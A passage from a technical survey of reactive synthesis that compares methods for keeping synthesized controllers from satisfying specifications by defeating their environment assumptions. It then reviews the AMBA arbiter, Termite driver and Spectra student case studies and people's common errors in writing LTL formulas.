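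The check's result doesn't reliably predict whether the controller will be usable. Conner and colleagues' specification for a delivery robot assumed that, infinitely often, each action is either not pending or just completed. But the robot decided whether to retry a failed action. In one synthesised controller, it could stop trying to move after a failure and attempt to place an item over and over. The move then stayed pending forever, which made the assumption false, so the specification no longer required the robot to make its delivery. The check flags this danger, but it also flagged specifications for the coffee maker and the river-crossing puzzle that led to usable controllers.

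A controller can also satisfy its specification while the robot never finishes its task. The formulation that Conner and colleagues recommend requires that, infinitely often, the robot reaches its goal or an action fails, so endless failures satisfy it.

A vacuity check looks for formulas that hold for a trivial reason. An engineer can check a finished controller this way by model checking whether any of its runs satisfies all the assumptions. The silent arbiter has no such run, so it satisfies the implication vacuously. But the Lego forklift stopped forever only if it was still at the station one step after driving forward. In other runs it left at once, so a check that looks for a single run satisfying the assumptions could miss the fault. Spectra's tools include a simpler check, which reports assumptions and guarantees that are trivially true or false. Both checks take some extra computation,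 and neither changes the controller.

An engineer could go further and reject every specification that lets a controller defeat an assumption. D'Ippolito and colleagues suggest such a guideline, called assumption compatibility, which requires that the environment can meet the assumptions whatever the controller does. A tool can check this by swapping the roles of the controller and the environment. Bloem and colleagues consider the condition rather strong. For example, a specification for two robots that share a narrow passage would fail it, because either robot could park there forever.

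In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) accept such specifications and restrict the controllers instead. In their example, two robots move in a maze with three columns and two rows. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the outer columns, so the robots can change rows only in the middle column. The controlled robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners, on the assumption that the other robot keeps visiting the other two.

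The GR(1) tool slugs returned a controller that can let the other robot move to the upper row, then move the controlled robot into the lower left corner and keep it there. The other robot can't return to that corner, so the assumption fails and the controlled robot never has to reach the upper left.

Majumdar and colleagues require a controller to be *non-conflicting*, meaning that after every finite run, the environment must still have some way to meet the assumptions that require something to recur. The parked robot violates this requirement, and so does the silent arbiter under either version of its guarantee. An engineer could not have written the requirement as another LTL guarantee, because an LTL formula is evaluated on one run at a time and this requirement depends on what else the environment could have done along the way.

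The number of symbolic steps grows no faster in the worst case than for ordinary GR(1), but the experiments show a cost:

| Maze with 3 columns, 20 rows and 20 goals per robot | Ordinary GR(1) | Non-conflicting |
|---|---|---|
| Robot can block the other | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
| Robot cannot block the other | 3,926 states, 37 s | 6,000 states, 163 s |

The 64-state controller is small because it wins by blocking. The second row is a fairer comparison of the computational cost.

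A non-conflicting controller can still block the other robot in practice. Suppose the other robot has to recharge in the lower left before going to the upper right. The controller may leave the upper right open but block the way back to the charger. The method assumes that the environment can use whichever option remains.

### Relying on the environment to cooperate

*Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (2015) ranks controllers by how much cooperation they need from the environment. At the highest level, the controller enforces both the assumptions and the guarantees by itself. The method always produces a controller at the highest possible level, so it favours the obvious single-client arbiter, which lets the client keep making requests, over the silent one.

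The method needs no extra input from the engineer, but it takes up to doubly exponential time, like ordinary LTL synthesis. The result can also be unsatisfactory when the environment doesn't help in the right way. In the maze, if the other robot stands still, no controller can make it move.

*Assume-Admissible Synthesis* (2015) treats the environment as a player with its own goals. One strategy dominates another if it succeeds whenever the other does and in at least one case where the other fails. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy dominates it. The controller has to win only against the environment's admissible strategies.

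If the client's goal is to satisfy the arbiter's assumptions, never making a request is not admissible, because a client that makes requests has a chance of success. The silent arbiter breaks its guarantee as soon as such a client makes a request, so this method rules that arbiter out. *Admissibility in Concurrent Games* (2017) justifies the method by assuming that the players are rational. This assumption suits a program that needs access to a bus, but not a wall or a faulty sensor, because these have no goals.

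According to *Dynamic Hierarchical Reactive Controller Synthesis* (2015), every winning strategy also qualifies under this rule. A robot that starts in a passage and only has to keep visiting it may therefore stay there, which meets its guarantee whatever the other robot does but stops the other robot from getting past. Majumdar and colleagues also point out that this method solves two synthesis problems instead of one.

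Assume-guarantee synthesis instead constructs both components. They must meet both specifications together, and each must meet its own specification with any partner that meets the partner's. This rules out a pair in which one component succeeds by making the other fail, but it can also reject a task that the two could do together. Bloem and colleagues give an example:

1. The first process turns a signal on infinitely often, but never twice in a row.
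2. The second process copies the signal one step later. This works with every permitted first process.
3. A new rule says that the copy must never be off twice in a row.

A first process that turned its signal on at every other step would now suit both specifications. But the first specification also permits a signal that comes on at every third step, and no second process can meet its specification when it receives that signal. The method therefore finds no solution.

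### Trying when success is uncertain

Some goals depend on the environment's choices. Suppose an output *o* must infinitely often be followed by an input *i*. The controller can't force *i* to occur, but it has a better chance of meeting the goal if it turns *o* on often than if it keeps *o* off. Requiring a best-effort strategy, meaning one that no other strategy dominates, therefore rules out a controller that always keeps *o* off.

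*Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023) covers goals in LTLf, a version of LTL for finite runs. Best-effort strategies always exist in this setting, and finding one is 2EXPTIME-complete. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) applies the idea to goals that the user arranges in tiers. If the environment's cooperation makes a goal enforceable, a best-effort strategy enforces it from then on.

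The best-effort principle doesn't exclude the silent arbiter if a tool applies it to the implication. If a winning strategy exists, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones. The silent arbiter is a winning strategy for the implication, so it also counts as best-effort. To exclude it, the goal has to be meeting the guarantees, not just satisfying the implication.

A dominant strategy does at least as well as every other strategy against every environment. Bloem and colleagues report that Damm and Finkbeiner's method takes doubly exponential time to find such a strategy for a single controller or prove that none exists. If several processes are known to have dominant strategies, the method can construct them even where ordinary distributed synthesis is undecidable.

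Almagor and Kupferman (2020), in *Good-Enough Synthesis*, call an input sequence hopeful if at least one output sequence satisfies the specification when paired with it. A good-enough controller must satisfy the specification on every hopeful input sequence. For the two-client arbiter with immediate grants, these are the sequences without a double request. The engineer therefore doesn't need to write an assumption that rules out double requests, so she can't get that assumption wrong. But after a double request, no output sequence can satisfy the specification, and the arbiter may ignore every later request. Best-effort and dominant strategies may also ignore later requests, because every strategy has already violated the specification by then.

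Most of the complexity of good-enough synthesis from LTL comes from making the automaton deterministic. *The 2-Token Theorem* (2025) considers the case where the user already has a deterministic parity automaton, which accepts or rejects a run based on the numbers, or priorities, that occur in it infinitely often. Checking whether a good-enough controller exists then takes polynomial time for any fixed number of priorities, and polynomial space in general. As with GR(1), this reduction depends on somebody supplying the specification in a more demanding form.

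### Behaving well after an assumption fails

A *k*-resilient controller must meet its guarantees even if safety assumptions are violated up to *k* times between undisturbed periods, provided those periods are long enough for it to recover. This excludes a controller that stops meeting its guarantees after one false sensor reading if it could have recovered. If tolerating violations of one assumption conflicts with tolerating violations of another, the tool shows the user the best available compromises. But resilience doesn't help with the immediate-grant arbiter after a double request, because no controller can then meet all the guarantees.

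Robust synthesis allows the system to break its guarantees, but only in proportion to how much the environment breaks its assumptions. For safety properties, a natural measure is the number of steps in which each side breaks a rule. Under this measure, robust synthesis excludes an arbiter that stops serving clients after one double request, because it can break its guarantees at every later step. An arbiter that refuses client 2 once and then continues normally breaks them in only one step.

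Granting the bus to both clients during the double request also counts as one violation. The count is therefore the same for a short wait and a collision on the bus. An engineer would probably consider the collision worse, so she has to give it more weight.

Robust methods usually optimise only for the worst case, so a controller may still do less than it could in easier conditions. They also still rely on liveness assumptions, since no finite run can show that something will never happen. They would therefore allow the forklift to wait forever for a wall to move if the specification assumes that the wall eventually disappears.

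Quantitative synthesis assigns penalties or rewards to behaviour and lets the tool optimise them. *Simple Synthesis of Reactive Systems with Tolerance for Unexpected Environmental Behavior* (Hagihara, Ueno and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates this with a door. Pressing "open" must open the door at the next step, and pressing "close" must eventually close it. The specification assumes that nobody presses both buttons at once.

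Their method awards one point at each step for each guarantee that holds, approximating "eventually" as "within two steps". It then maximises the worst-case long-run average of these points. An ordinary controller scored 1, and the one their method produced scored 3/2. If somebody presses both buttons at every other step, the ordinary controller keeps the door open, while the new one satisfies both requests every time.

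But suppose somebody holds both buttons down. If the door stays open, the "open" guarantee always holds and the "close" guarantee never does, for an average of 1. Staying closed also gives an average of 1. If the door alternates, the "open" guarantee holds half the time and the "close" guarantee always does, for an average of 3/2. To get the higher score, a controller must therefore keep opening and closing the door. If "open" had more than twice the weight of "close", keeping the door open would score higher, so the door's behavior depends on the weights.

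Hagihara and colleagues note that greater tolerance can also require a much larger controller and more computation. Another approach models the environment as random instead of hostile and maximises the chance of success. Somebody then has to supply the probabilities, and a controller that is best against random behaviour may fail against a hostile environment.

### Repairing the specification after a failure

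Robust controllers have to tolerate violations that somebody anticipated. In *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) instead start from an actual violation and search for weaker specifications that are consistent with it and still realizable. They try to weaken the guarantees as little as possible.

Georgescu and colleagues use the example of the two-client arbiter with the external signal *a*. The specification assumes that *a* is always on, but in operation it is off at the first step. An earlier method repaired the specification by dropping both the assumption and the rule against grants while *a* is off. Georgescu and colleagues point out that weakening the assumption to GF *a* preserves all the guarantees. In all five of their case studies, they found repairs that kept every original guarantee.

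However, a repair can keep the text of the guarantees without keeping their effect. Another repair they mention is the assumption G((g1 ∨ g2) → a), that *a* is on whenever either client has a grant. This is logically equivalent to the guarantee that there are no grants while *a* is off. Suppose client 1 makes a request and *a* then stays off forever. If the arbiter obeys this guarantee, the assumption holds but the request never gets a grant, so the arbiter fails. Under the ordinary implication, it can win only by issuing a grant while *a* is off, which makes the assumption false and so releases the arbiter from the guarantee against such grants.

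Georgescu and colleagues propose general criteria for choosing between repairs, including how many guarantees survive and how robust the specification is to later violations. These criteria can favour GF *a*, but one observation of *a* being off doesn't show that it will always come back on. The method also acts only after the first violation, by which time the original controller may already have done something harmful.

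### General principles and further specification

These methods differ in how much they ask of the engineer:

| Method | Principle applied to every specification | What the engineer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Strict implication | Keep safety rules until the environment breaks a safety assumption | nothing |
| Well-separation and vacuity checks | Look for success that depends on failed assumptions or trivial formulas | a repair, if needed |
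| Non-conflicting synthesis | Leave the environment a way to meet its recurring assumptions | nothing |
| Cooperative synthesis | Rely on as little help as possible | nothing |
| Assume-admissible synthesis | Expect others to pursue their goals sensibly | the other players' goals |
| Assume-guarantee synthesis | Work with every partner that meets its specification | a specification for each component |
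| Best-effort, dominant and good-enough strategies | Succeed where the environment allows it | nothing |
| Synthesis for multi-tier goals | Achieve what becomes enforceable | the tiers |
| *k*-resilience | Recover from limited violations | a choice between compromises |
| Robust synthesis | Keep failures in proportion | an error measure |
| Quantitative synthesis | Optimise a score | costs or weights |
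| Learned degradation | Preserve as much of the specification as possible | a choice between repairs, or acceptance of the general criteria |

A principle can improve every specification because the labels "assumption" and "guarantee" carry information that is lost when the specification is reduced to a plain implication. An engineer who writes the assumption that the other robot keeps visiting its corners is usually describing what she expects, and doesn't mean that her own robot should block the other one. A tool can treat assumptions this way without asking her each time.

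Somebody still has to decide whether the convention fits the application. Bloem and colleagues give one ranking of outcomes for cooperating components and another for error-resilient synthesis. When the guarantees fail, the cooperative ranking places outcomes where the assumptions hold above those where they fail too. The error-resilient ranking reverses that order, because failed assumptions excuse the controller's failure to meet its guarantees. No method can follow both rankings, and Bloem and colleagues conclude that "*the* perfect solution may not exist", since the best choice may depend on the application.

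Weights, tiers and error measures are further specification. They can still save effort, as the penalty for unnecessary grants does, but the engineer can get them wrong. In the door example, equal weights seem neutral but can produce behaviour that nobody wants.

### Why no principle supplies a missing guarantee

Suppose two engineers write the same arbiter specification, requiring mutual exclusion and an eventual grant for every request. The first forgot to forbid unrequested grants, while the second left that rule out deliberately because she wants each client to have a fixed time slot whether or not it asks. The first would reject an arbiter that alternates grants between clients regardless of requests, but the second needs one. Any synthesis method that receives only the formula gets the same input from both engineers, so whatever it returns will be wrong for one of them.

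A tool could adopt a default, such as preferring controllers that turn outputs on as rarely as possible. This would exclude the alternating arbiter, which would help the first engineer but fail the second. It would also be dangerous for a cooling fan that should run unless there is a reason to stop it. Such a default is a guess about what engineers usually want, and they have to notice when it is wrong.

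Better synthesis methods would address only some of the Lego forklift's failures. Non-conflicting synthesis would exclude the controller that stopped forever at the station, and robust synthesis addresses the kind of failure that followed false sensor readings. But the early specification did not distinguish lifting a lowered fork from lifting one that was already up, so a controller could meet every assumption and guarantee, cooperate with its environment and still destroy the lifting mechanism.

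## Whether the specification is easier to write than the program

Synthesis spares an engineer the programming, but this helps little if writing the specification takes as much work as writing the program. The best-documented test case is the arbiter of the Advanced High-performance Bus (AHB), part of ARM's AMBA standard. Bloem and colleagues wrote a specification for the arbiter and also built it by hand. Other researchers later rewrote the specification.

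### What the AHB arbiter does

The AHB connects up to 16 masters, such as processor cores, with up to 16 slaves, such as memories. A master starts each read or write, and a slave only responds. The arbiter chooses which master may use the bus, and Master 0 has it when nobody makes a request. Several features make this arbiter harder to specify than the one with two clients:

- A master can transfer data in a burst, which is a series of transfers of fixed or open length.
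- A master can ask for a locked access, which the arbiter must not interrupt.
- A slave that needs more time keeps its ready signal off, and the bus can change hands only while that signal is on.
- One master can send an address while another sends data and others make requests.

### What Bloem and colleagues had to write

The specification has 4 assumptions and 11 guarantees. The assumptions are that the slave is ready infinitely often, that a master asks for a lock only when it also asks for the bus, that a master eventually drops its request during a locked burst of unspecified length, and that every input is off at the start.

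To state the guarantees, the specification adds three signals that are not in the standard. DECIDE is on when the arbiter chooses the next master, LOCKED records whether that master asked for a lock, and START is on when its access begins. Nine of the eleven guarantees mention at least one of these signals. The handwritten arbiter had similar signals, but these three describe stages of the arbiter's internal work, which the specification's writers had to design.

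Some properties did not fit GR(1), so Bloem and colleagues translated them by hand into automata. The assumption about bursts of open length is one line of LTL:

G((locked ∧ open-length) → X F ¬request)

Its automaton has three states. In state 0 the master has no obligation, and in state 1 it still has to drop its request. In state 2 it has just dropped the request, but a new obligation began at the same step. Writing this down takes a starting condition, five rules for moving between the states, and a condition that state 0 or state 2 recurs. The guarantee that nobody interrupts a locked burst of four transfers needs six states, because the automaton has to count the transfers.

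They also had to add a fairness guarantee. The standard does not require the arbiter to give every master a turn, so fixed priorities would be equally valid. But they note that without a fairness guarantee, the arbiter need not serve any master. It could leave the bus with Master 0 forever by never turning DECIDE on again after the first step. An engineer who programs the arbiter also has to choose a policy, but any policy she would think of would serve some master. Even the fairness guarantee they added protects only a master that keeps its request on. One that repeatedly drops and renews its request may never get the bus.

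The synthesized and handwritten circuits were about the same size for one master, but the handwritten circuit hardly grew as the number of masters increased, and at ten masters the synthesized one was a hundred times larger. Synthesis time rose from a few seconds for two masters to about an hour and a half for ten and 21 hours for twelve.

### The rewritten specification

*Synthesis of AMBA AHB from Formal Specification* (Godhal, Chatterjee and Henzinger, 2010) adds a signal from the standard that the first specification left out. A master uses this signal to indicate whether a transfer is the first in a sequence or a later one, or that there is no transfer. The paper also changes the rule for when a master gives up its lock, following ARM's documentation. These changes make the auxiliary signals START and LOCKED unnecessary but introduce another, GRANTED.

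| | First specification | Rewritten specification |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 4 | 9 |
| Guarantees | 11 | 12 |
| Synthesis time for 10 masters | 18,789 s | 630 s |
| Circuit size for 10 masters | 45,912 gates | 2,825 gates |
| Most masters in their experiments | 10 | 16 |

The circuit for ten masters became 16 times smaller, and synthesis became about 30 times faster. The speed-up is only about ninefold compared with the hour and a half that Bloem and colleagues reported in 2011, although the two figures may come from different machines. With the new specification, the tool produced an arbiter for 16 masters, the maximum the standard allows, in about an hour.

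*Synthesis of AMBA AHB from formal specification* (Godhal, Chatterjee and Henzinger, 2013), the journal version of this work, reports that important assumptions were missing from the first specification. One added assumption is that the burst type does not change while the slave isn't ready. Without it, the tool had to construct an arbiter that could cope with such changes, even though they should never happen.

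A missing assumption can make a controller larger than necessary but not wrong, because a controller that meets its guarantees without the assumption also meets them with it. There was no sign that the first specification lacked an assumption. It was realizable, and the arbiter worked with handwritten masters. Bloem and colleagues had even credited the synthesis algorithm with helping them make the specification complete.

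Both groups were therefore doing design work. Bloem and colleagues found that adding one variable, which copies the current master's request, let the tool handle considerably larger arbiters. They also report that the size of the resulting circuit depends strongly on how one writes the specification. Two equivalent formulations describe the same behaviour, but an engineer who wants a good circuit has to know which one suits the algorithm, much as a programmer has to know which code runs fast.

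Some of the difficulty came from the tool, however. In *Revisiting the AMBA AHB bus case study*, Filippidis and Murray (2015) traced the enormous strategies in earlier studies to the tool, which stored them as binary decision diagrams and did not reorder the variables during construction. These diagrams represent large sets compactly, but their size can depend heavily on the order of the variables. With reordering switched on, Filippidis and Murray synthesised strategies for 18 masters from both the original specification and their own revision. Reordering therefore removed the size limit without any change to the specification, although they also report that their changes to the case study reduced synthesis time significantly.

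*Parameterized Synthesis Case Study* (2014) avoids repeating the synthesis for each number of masters. The tool synthesises a component that serves a single master, and engineers can connect any number of copies in a ring. The component has 14 states and took about an hour to synthesise. This regains an advantage of the handwritten arbiter, whose design hardly depends on the number of masters. But the researchers chose the ring themselves and needed several special techniques to make the synthesis feasible.

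### Length

Bloem and colleagues describe their specification as shorter than an implementation in Verilog, but they give no line counts. Figures do exist for Termite, a tool that synthesises device drivers, which are the programs an operating system uses to control hardware. Its user models the operating system and the device in a language similar to C, and the tool fills the gaps in a template for the driver. Ryzhyk and Walker report the results for eight drivers in *Developing a Practical Reactive Synthesis Tool*:

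| Device | Lines of specification | Lines of synthesised code |
|---|---|---|
| Webcam | 487 | 113 |
| 16450 serial port | 289 | 74 |
| Exynos serial port | 380 | 37 |
| STM SPI controller | 317 | 24 |
| Exynos SPI controller | 327 | 40 |
| Exynos I2C controller | 326 | 79 |
| Real-time clock | 370 | 84 |
| IDE disk controller | 668 | 94 |

Altogether, 3,164 lines of specification produced 545 lines of driver code, a ratio of almost six to one. This does not surprise Ryzhyk and Walker, because engineers usually design devices to be simple to control. In checkers, by contrast, the rules are short but a winning strategy is complicated, and the same is true of the short formulas that provably need enormous controllers.

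They conclude that synthesis improves productivity only if engineers reuse specifications. A model of the operating system can serve a whole class of drivers, such as all network drivers, and hardware designers already write models of their devices for simulation and testing. Engineers would have to reuse about 83 per cent of the lines in these eight specifications before the remainder was shorter than the drivers. Line counts are only a rough measure of effort, since a line of a device model may take less thought than a line of a driver.

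Ryzhyk, Walker and colleagues (2014), in *User-Guided Device Driver Synthesis*, expected each driver to require little extra work. An engineer would insert some calls into an existing device model and extend the operating system model for any unusual features. But they had not finished their program for converting device models automatically, so they translated existing models by hand or wrote new ones. Their experiments show that reuse is possible in principle but do not measure how much work it saves.

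The length of the models matters less if the engineer would otherwise write the whole driver by hand and verify it, since Termite can check that driver against the same models. Synthesis compares worst when she would otherwise have written 37 lines of code for a serial port and only tested them.

### Working time

Almost all the published times measure computation rather than human work. Termite took between 25 and 645 seconds to compute a strategy for each driver, compared with one second for the Lego forklift. For human time, Ryzhyk and Walker report only that a typical debugging session with Termite lasted a few minutes. Before they had the interactive debugger, tracing a synthesis failure by reading the specification could take unpredictably long.

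None of the papers on the AMBA arbiter (by Bloem and colleagues and by Godhal and colleagues), Termite or the forklift reports how many hours people spent on the specification. Maoz and Ringert do not compare the forklift's specification with a handwritten controller. Bloem and colleagues come closest, since they made both a handwritten and a synthesized arbiter, but they compare the sizes of the circuits and describe the effort only in words. Whichever version they made first, they could use what they learned from it when making the second.

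In a fair test, two groups of similar engineers would start from the same informal requirements. One group would write a specification and the other a program, and the hours and remaining faults would be recorded for both. None of these case studies included such a test. Synthesis researchers wrote all of the specifications, often to demonstrate their own tools, and they chose components that suited the method. The AMBA specifications leave out optional features such as split transfers, and Termite cannot synthesise the code for direct memory access that fast network controllers need.

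These limitations could bias the result in either direction. Experts who know the algorithm probably write specifications faster than an ordinary engineer would, but they had immature tools and lacked the libraries and experience that programmers usually have. The case studies show that people can specify controllers of this size, but not that specifying them takes less time than programming them.

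### Skill

In the AMBA study, reading the specification took less expertise than writing it. ARM's helpdesk staff quickly found errors in a preliminary version, which Bloem and colleagues offer as anecdotal evidence that people without experience in formal methods can understand such specifications. However, the staff knew the bus very well and did not have to write the formulas or the automata.

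Writing specifications is error-prone even for specialists. Ryzhyk and colleagues found that the state machines and temporal logic used in earlier synthesis tools, including their own first version of Termite, were difficult for experts in formal methods. They therefore made Termite's new language resemble C, so that engineers can use their existing skills to write models much as they would write a test program. However, this also makes writing the specification look more like programming.

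Godhal and colleagues' specification for a bus master appears to contain a slip. Three signals, LEN1, LEN4 and LENX, select the length of a transfer, and one assumption is supposed to prevent them from conflicting. As printed, it consists of three formulas, including LENX → (¬LEN1 ∨ ¬LEN4). These formulas are logically equivalent and exclude only the case where all three signals are on. Replacing each ∨ with ∧ would prevent any two signals from being on at once.

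If LEN1 and LENX are both on when an idle master gets the bus, the guarantees require both a single transfer and a burst of open length. The tool still produced a circuit, so either it received different formulas or the synthesised master avoids the case where the guarantees conflict.

The forklift required a different skill, deciding how to represent a physical machine. Its distance sensors measure up to 255 cm in 1 cm steps, and that many possible values could make synthesis impractical, so Maoz and Ringert reduced them to "close" (under 20 cm) and "far". They also wanted the robot to back away from its cargo before turning, but the specification counts execution steps and has no measure of how long a physical movement takes. They solved this with a guarantee that forbids turning near cargo and an assumption that backing away or turning eventually clears the sensors, unless the robot stops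 or drives forward.

Even simple requirements can produce awkward formulas. The forklift must not drop cargo at the station where it picked it up, so it has to leave the station between lifting and dropping. With q for lifting, r for dropping and p for being away from a station, the LTL version is:

G((q ∧ ¬r) → (¬r W (p ∧ ¬r)))

Maoz and Ringert instead used a named pattern for "p becomes true between q and r", which their specification language, Spectra, translates into a formula. The engineer doesn't have to write the formula herself, but she still has to realise that leaving the station expresses the requirement.

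Termite's users need similar knowledge to write a driver or its specification, and they may also end up writing part of the driver while debugging. When they play against a counter-strategy, they enter the commands they expect from a correct driver. In the worst case, they could write the whole driver this way before finding the fault. Ryzhyk and Walker therefore recommend starting with a small part of the driver, such as initialisation, and adding features one at a time. Godhal and colleagues, who specified the bus master with one-bit addresses and data before extending them to 32 bits, give similar advice.

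### Making changes later

The case for specifications is stronger when changing a finished system. Bloem and colleagues consider their AMBA specification much easier to modify than a Verilog implementation. Maoz and Ringert added the forklift's emergency stop with a single guarantee, which changed the controller's behaviour in almost every state. But a good programmer could also put such a check in one place, so the example does not show that a handwritten controller would have needed many changes.

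The advantage applies only when the engineer changes the specification. Bloem and colleagues admit that the synthesised circuit is hard to modify by hand. The first version of Termite produced correct drivers, but they were bloated and badly structured, so programmers could not maintain them and the developers of Linux and other major operating systems did not adopt them. Ryzhyk and colleagues eventually decided that trying to produce a finished driver without the user's involvement was a serious mistake.

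The later version of Termite lets the user edit the generated code. It keeps her changes, checks whether they are compatible with the specification, and completes the rest. For the eight drivers, Termite generated 60 to 90 per cent of the code fully automatically. Some of the manual changes improved the code's speed or structure. Others were necessary because the tool had written code that read variables inside the device model, which a real driver cannot access.

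Ryzhyk and Walker use a jukebox controller to illustrate the choice between editing the specification and editing the code. The controller had to play every record a customer selected, and the first synthesised version left each record on the turntable afterwards. This satisfied the specification but delayed the next song. They added one command to the code to return the record to the drum, and they say that such changes are usually easier to make in the code than in the specification.

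Changing the jukebox's specification looks just as easy. The original goal is that, infinitely often, no selection is waiting. If the goal also required the mechanical arm to be up at those moments, the controller would have to put the record away. But the specification's writer thought of this requirement only after seeing what the controller did without it.

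## How well people write and read temporal specifications

Synthesis researchers wrote the specifications for the AMBA arbiter, Termite and the forklift, so those projects show little about how well other engineers would write them. In *Using Reactive Synthesis*, Ma’ayan and Maoz (2023) followed 20 students at Tel Aviv University who could program well but had no background in formal methods. More than half had student jobs as software engineers.

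### A semester of synthesis at Tel Aviv

The students worked in teams of two for a 13-week semester and used Spectra, the language of the forklift specification. After a four-week introduction, they specified controllers for a robot that avoids obstacles, a patrolling robot, a vacuum cleaner and the traffic lights at a junction. The median specification had 47 lines for the obstacle-avoiding robot and about 200 for the junction. Ma’ayan and Maoz analysed 599 versions of 88 specifications and 2,809 messages from the teams' Slack channels.

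Twelve per cent of the specifications that the students committed were unrealizable. This figure includes unfinished work, because Ma'ayan and Maoz had asked for frequent commits. But unrealizability also took up about a tenth of the discussion. A small change could make a realizable specification unrealizable, so several teams added one guarantee at a time and rechecked realizability after each, as programmers do with tests.

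Unrealizable cores often helped. One team's core for the junction showed that permanent fog would stop the cars, so the team assumed that the fog clears infinitely often. The next core showed the same problem with road works, so the team added the same assumption for them. The specification was still unrealizable, because fog and road works could alternate, each clearing infinitely often but never both at once.

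As specifications grew, the tools became less useful. One team had to wait at least half an hour for a core, which contained 14 statements from all over the specification. Another got a counter-strategy with more than 200 states and preferred to try a different approach. Some teams removed parts of the specification and put them back one by one, or made changes until the error disappeared, without learning its cause.

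Specifications that were not well-separated were less common but harder to notice, because the tool still produced a controller. Students often discovered the problem only after watching the controller for some time. One team had assumed that an engine fault ends in the same step that the robot reaches its starting point. But the environment moves first, so whether the fault ended was decided before the robot moved. The team fixed this by letting the fault end one step later.

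All participants reported bugs in specifications that they had first thought correct and that had passed checks for realizability and well-separation. For example, one team wrote the rules for a "freeze mode" as assumptions when they should have been guarantees, and the specification still passed both checks.

Students found such bugs mainly by running the controller in a simulation, which they had to program themselves. The simulated environment had to satisfy the specification's assumptions, since otherwise the controller's behaviour proved nothing. Random simulation also missed rare cases. One team had concluded that everything worked before it saw some faults, which appeared only once in many runs. Students still had to test the controller to find out whether the specification was right, although they did not have to test whether the controller met it.

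Some of the feedback was favourable. Several teams said that synthesis made them think about correctness from the start, whereas a programmer can begin with code that works in only some cases. They also recommended it for controllers that depend heavily on their environment. One team thought the junction suited synthesis best for this reason, but that ordinary programming would have been much easier for the other tasks. Another estimated that 20 to 30 lines of specification could replace hundreds of lines of code, though it did not count the lines.

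The same team found that a poor choice of model could force them to start again, while a programmer can usually make a quick fix. This qualifies Ehlers and Raman's point that nobody has to rebuild the system when the specification changes. Their point holds when a requirement changes, but less so when the engineer has chosen the wrong signals to describe the problem.

Programmers also find bugs in code they thought was correct, and the study had no control group that programmed the same controllers, so the results don't show whether synthesis led to more faults or fewer. Maoz helped develop Spectra, and the course graded students partly on how well they documented their work, which may have affected what they reported. Ma’ayan and Maoz also deliberately did not teach LTL or explain how the synthesiser works, and doing so might have prevented some of the difficulties. The study still shows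 that ordinary users on small projects wrote specifications that passed both automatic checks but were wrong.

### Writing formulas is harder than reading them

Some of these bugs came from misunderstanding the task, but people also misunderstand the logic itself. Two researchers at Brown University attended a talk on robot planning whose introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. This incident led to *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), which tested how well people understand LTL. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to other groups and to LTLf.

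Participants explained formulas in English and translated English sentences into formulas. The sentences described simple systems, such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers, with the 2022 paper's groups in the first three rows:

| Group | People | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic students, 2021 | 57 | 23% | 47% |
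| Researchers who had used LTL | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| Logic students, 2022 | 11 | 24% | 47% |
| Embedded systems students, before a lecture on LTL | 31 | 48% | 66% |
| Embedded systems students, after the lecture | 24 | 39% | 63% |
| Students on a synthesis course, 2023 | 22 | 16% | 21% |
| Students on a synthesis course, 2024 | 18 | 16% | 25% |
| Researchers at a symposium on LTLf | 24 | 20% | 34% |

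The last three groups answered for both LTL and LTLf. Every group made more mistakes when writing formulas than when explaining them. This is consistent with the AMBA study, in which ARM's helpdesk staff found errors in formulas they might not have been able to write.

These percentages are not the error rates to expect in ordinary work. For the 2022 paper, Greenman and colleagues first tried many questions on 90 students and kept those that revealed the most misconceptions. Participants also had no tool to show them what their formulas meant, and the researchers at the symposium had little time. But the formulas were far simpler than a real specification.

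Some of the wrong answers came from ambiguous English. "Blue will turn on" can mean that the blue light is on at some point, or that it changes from off to on. In the 2021 class, 18 answers were correct under a reading the researchers had not intended. This ambiguity is a weakness in the test, but engineers also face it when they formalise requirements written in English.

### The commonest misreadings

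The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out a G. In the arbiter's specification, this would turn G(r1 → F g1) into r1 → F g1, which applies only to a request at the first step. The arbiter could then ignore every later request from client 1. The shorter formula is easier to satisfy, so the realizability check would not reveal the mistake.

Participants also had trouble with p U q ("until"), which is the weak until, p W q, with the added requirement that q eventually holds. About half of the 2021 class and 9 of the 11 students in 2022 overlooked this requirement. Others believed that p must become false when q becomes true. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) presents this misreading alongside the correct reading.

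A mistake about F shows how a formula can look right and still allow too much. Participants had to write a formula for "the red light is on in exactly one state". A common answer was:

F(red ∧ X G ¬red)

It seems to require that red comes on and then stays off forever. But it is also true of this run:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | on | off | on | off |
| Is red on now and off forever afterwards? | no | no | yes | no |

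F requires the condition in brackets to hold at some step, and it holds at step 3. The formula is therefore true, although the light was on twice. People who write it seem to assume that F selects the first step at which red is on. A correct formula is:

¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red)

This requires red to be off at every step before the step that satisfies the bracketed formula. Step 3 no longer qualifies because red was on at step 1, and step 1 doesn't qualify because red comes on again later.

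In the 2022 paper, 12 students in one class, three in the next, and some of the researchers made this mistake about F. In the 2024 paper, 14 people, including researchers at the symposium, gave the wrong formula for "exactly once".

Suppose an engineer used the wrong formula to specify that an infusion pump releases exactly one dose. A controller that released three doses and then stopped would satisfy the formula. The same mistake in an assumption would be less dangerous. The assumption would rule out fewer environment behaviors than the engineer meant, so the controller would have to handle more cases. At worst, the specification would become unrealizable, and the tool would report that.

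Even specialists can make mistakes when discussing such formulas. *Little Tricky Logic* lists G(red) U ¬red as a common wrong answer and calls it unsatisfiable, but the formula is true of every run in which red is off at the first step, because there are then no earlier steps at which G(red) must hold.

### Judging everything that a specification allows

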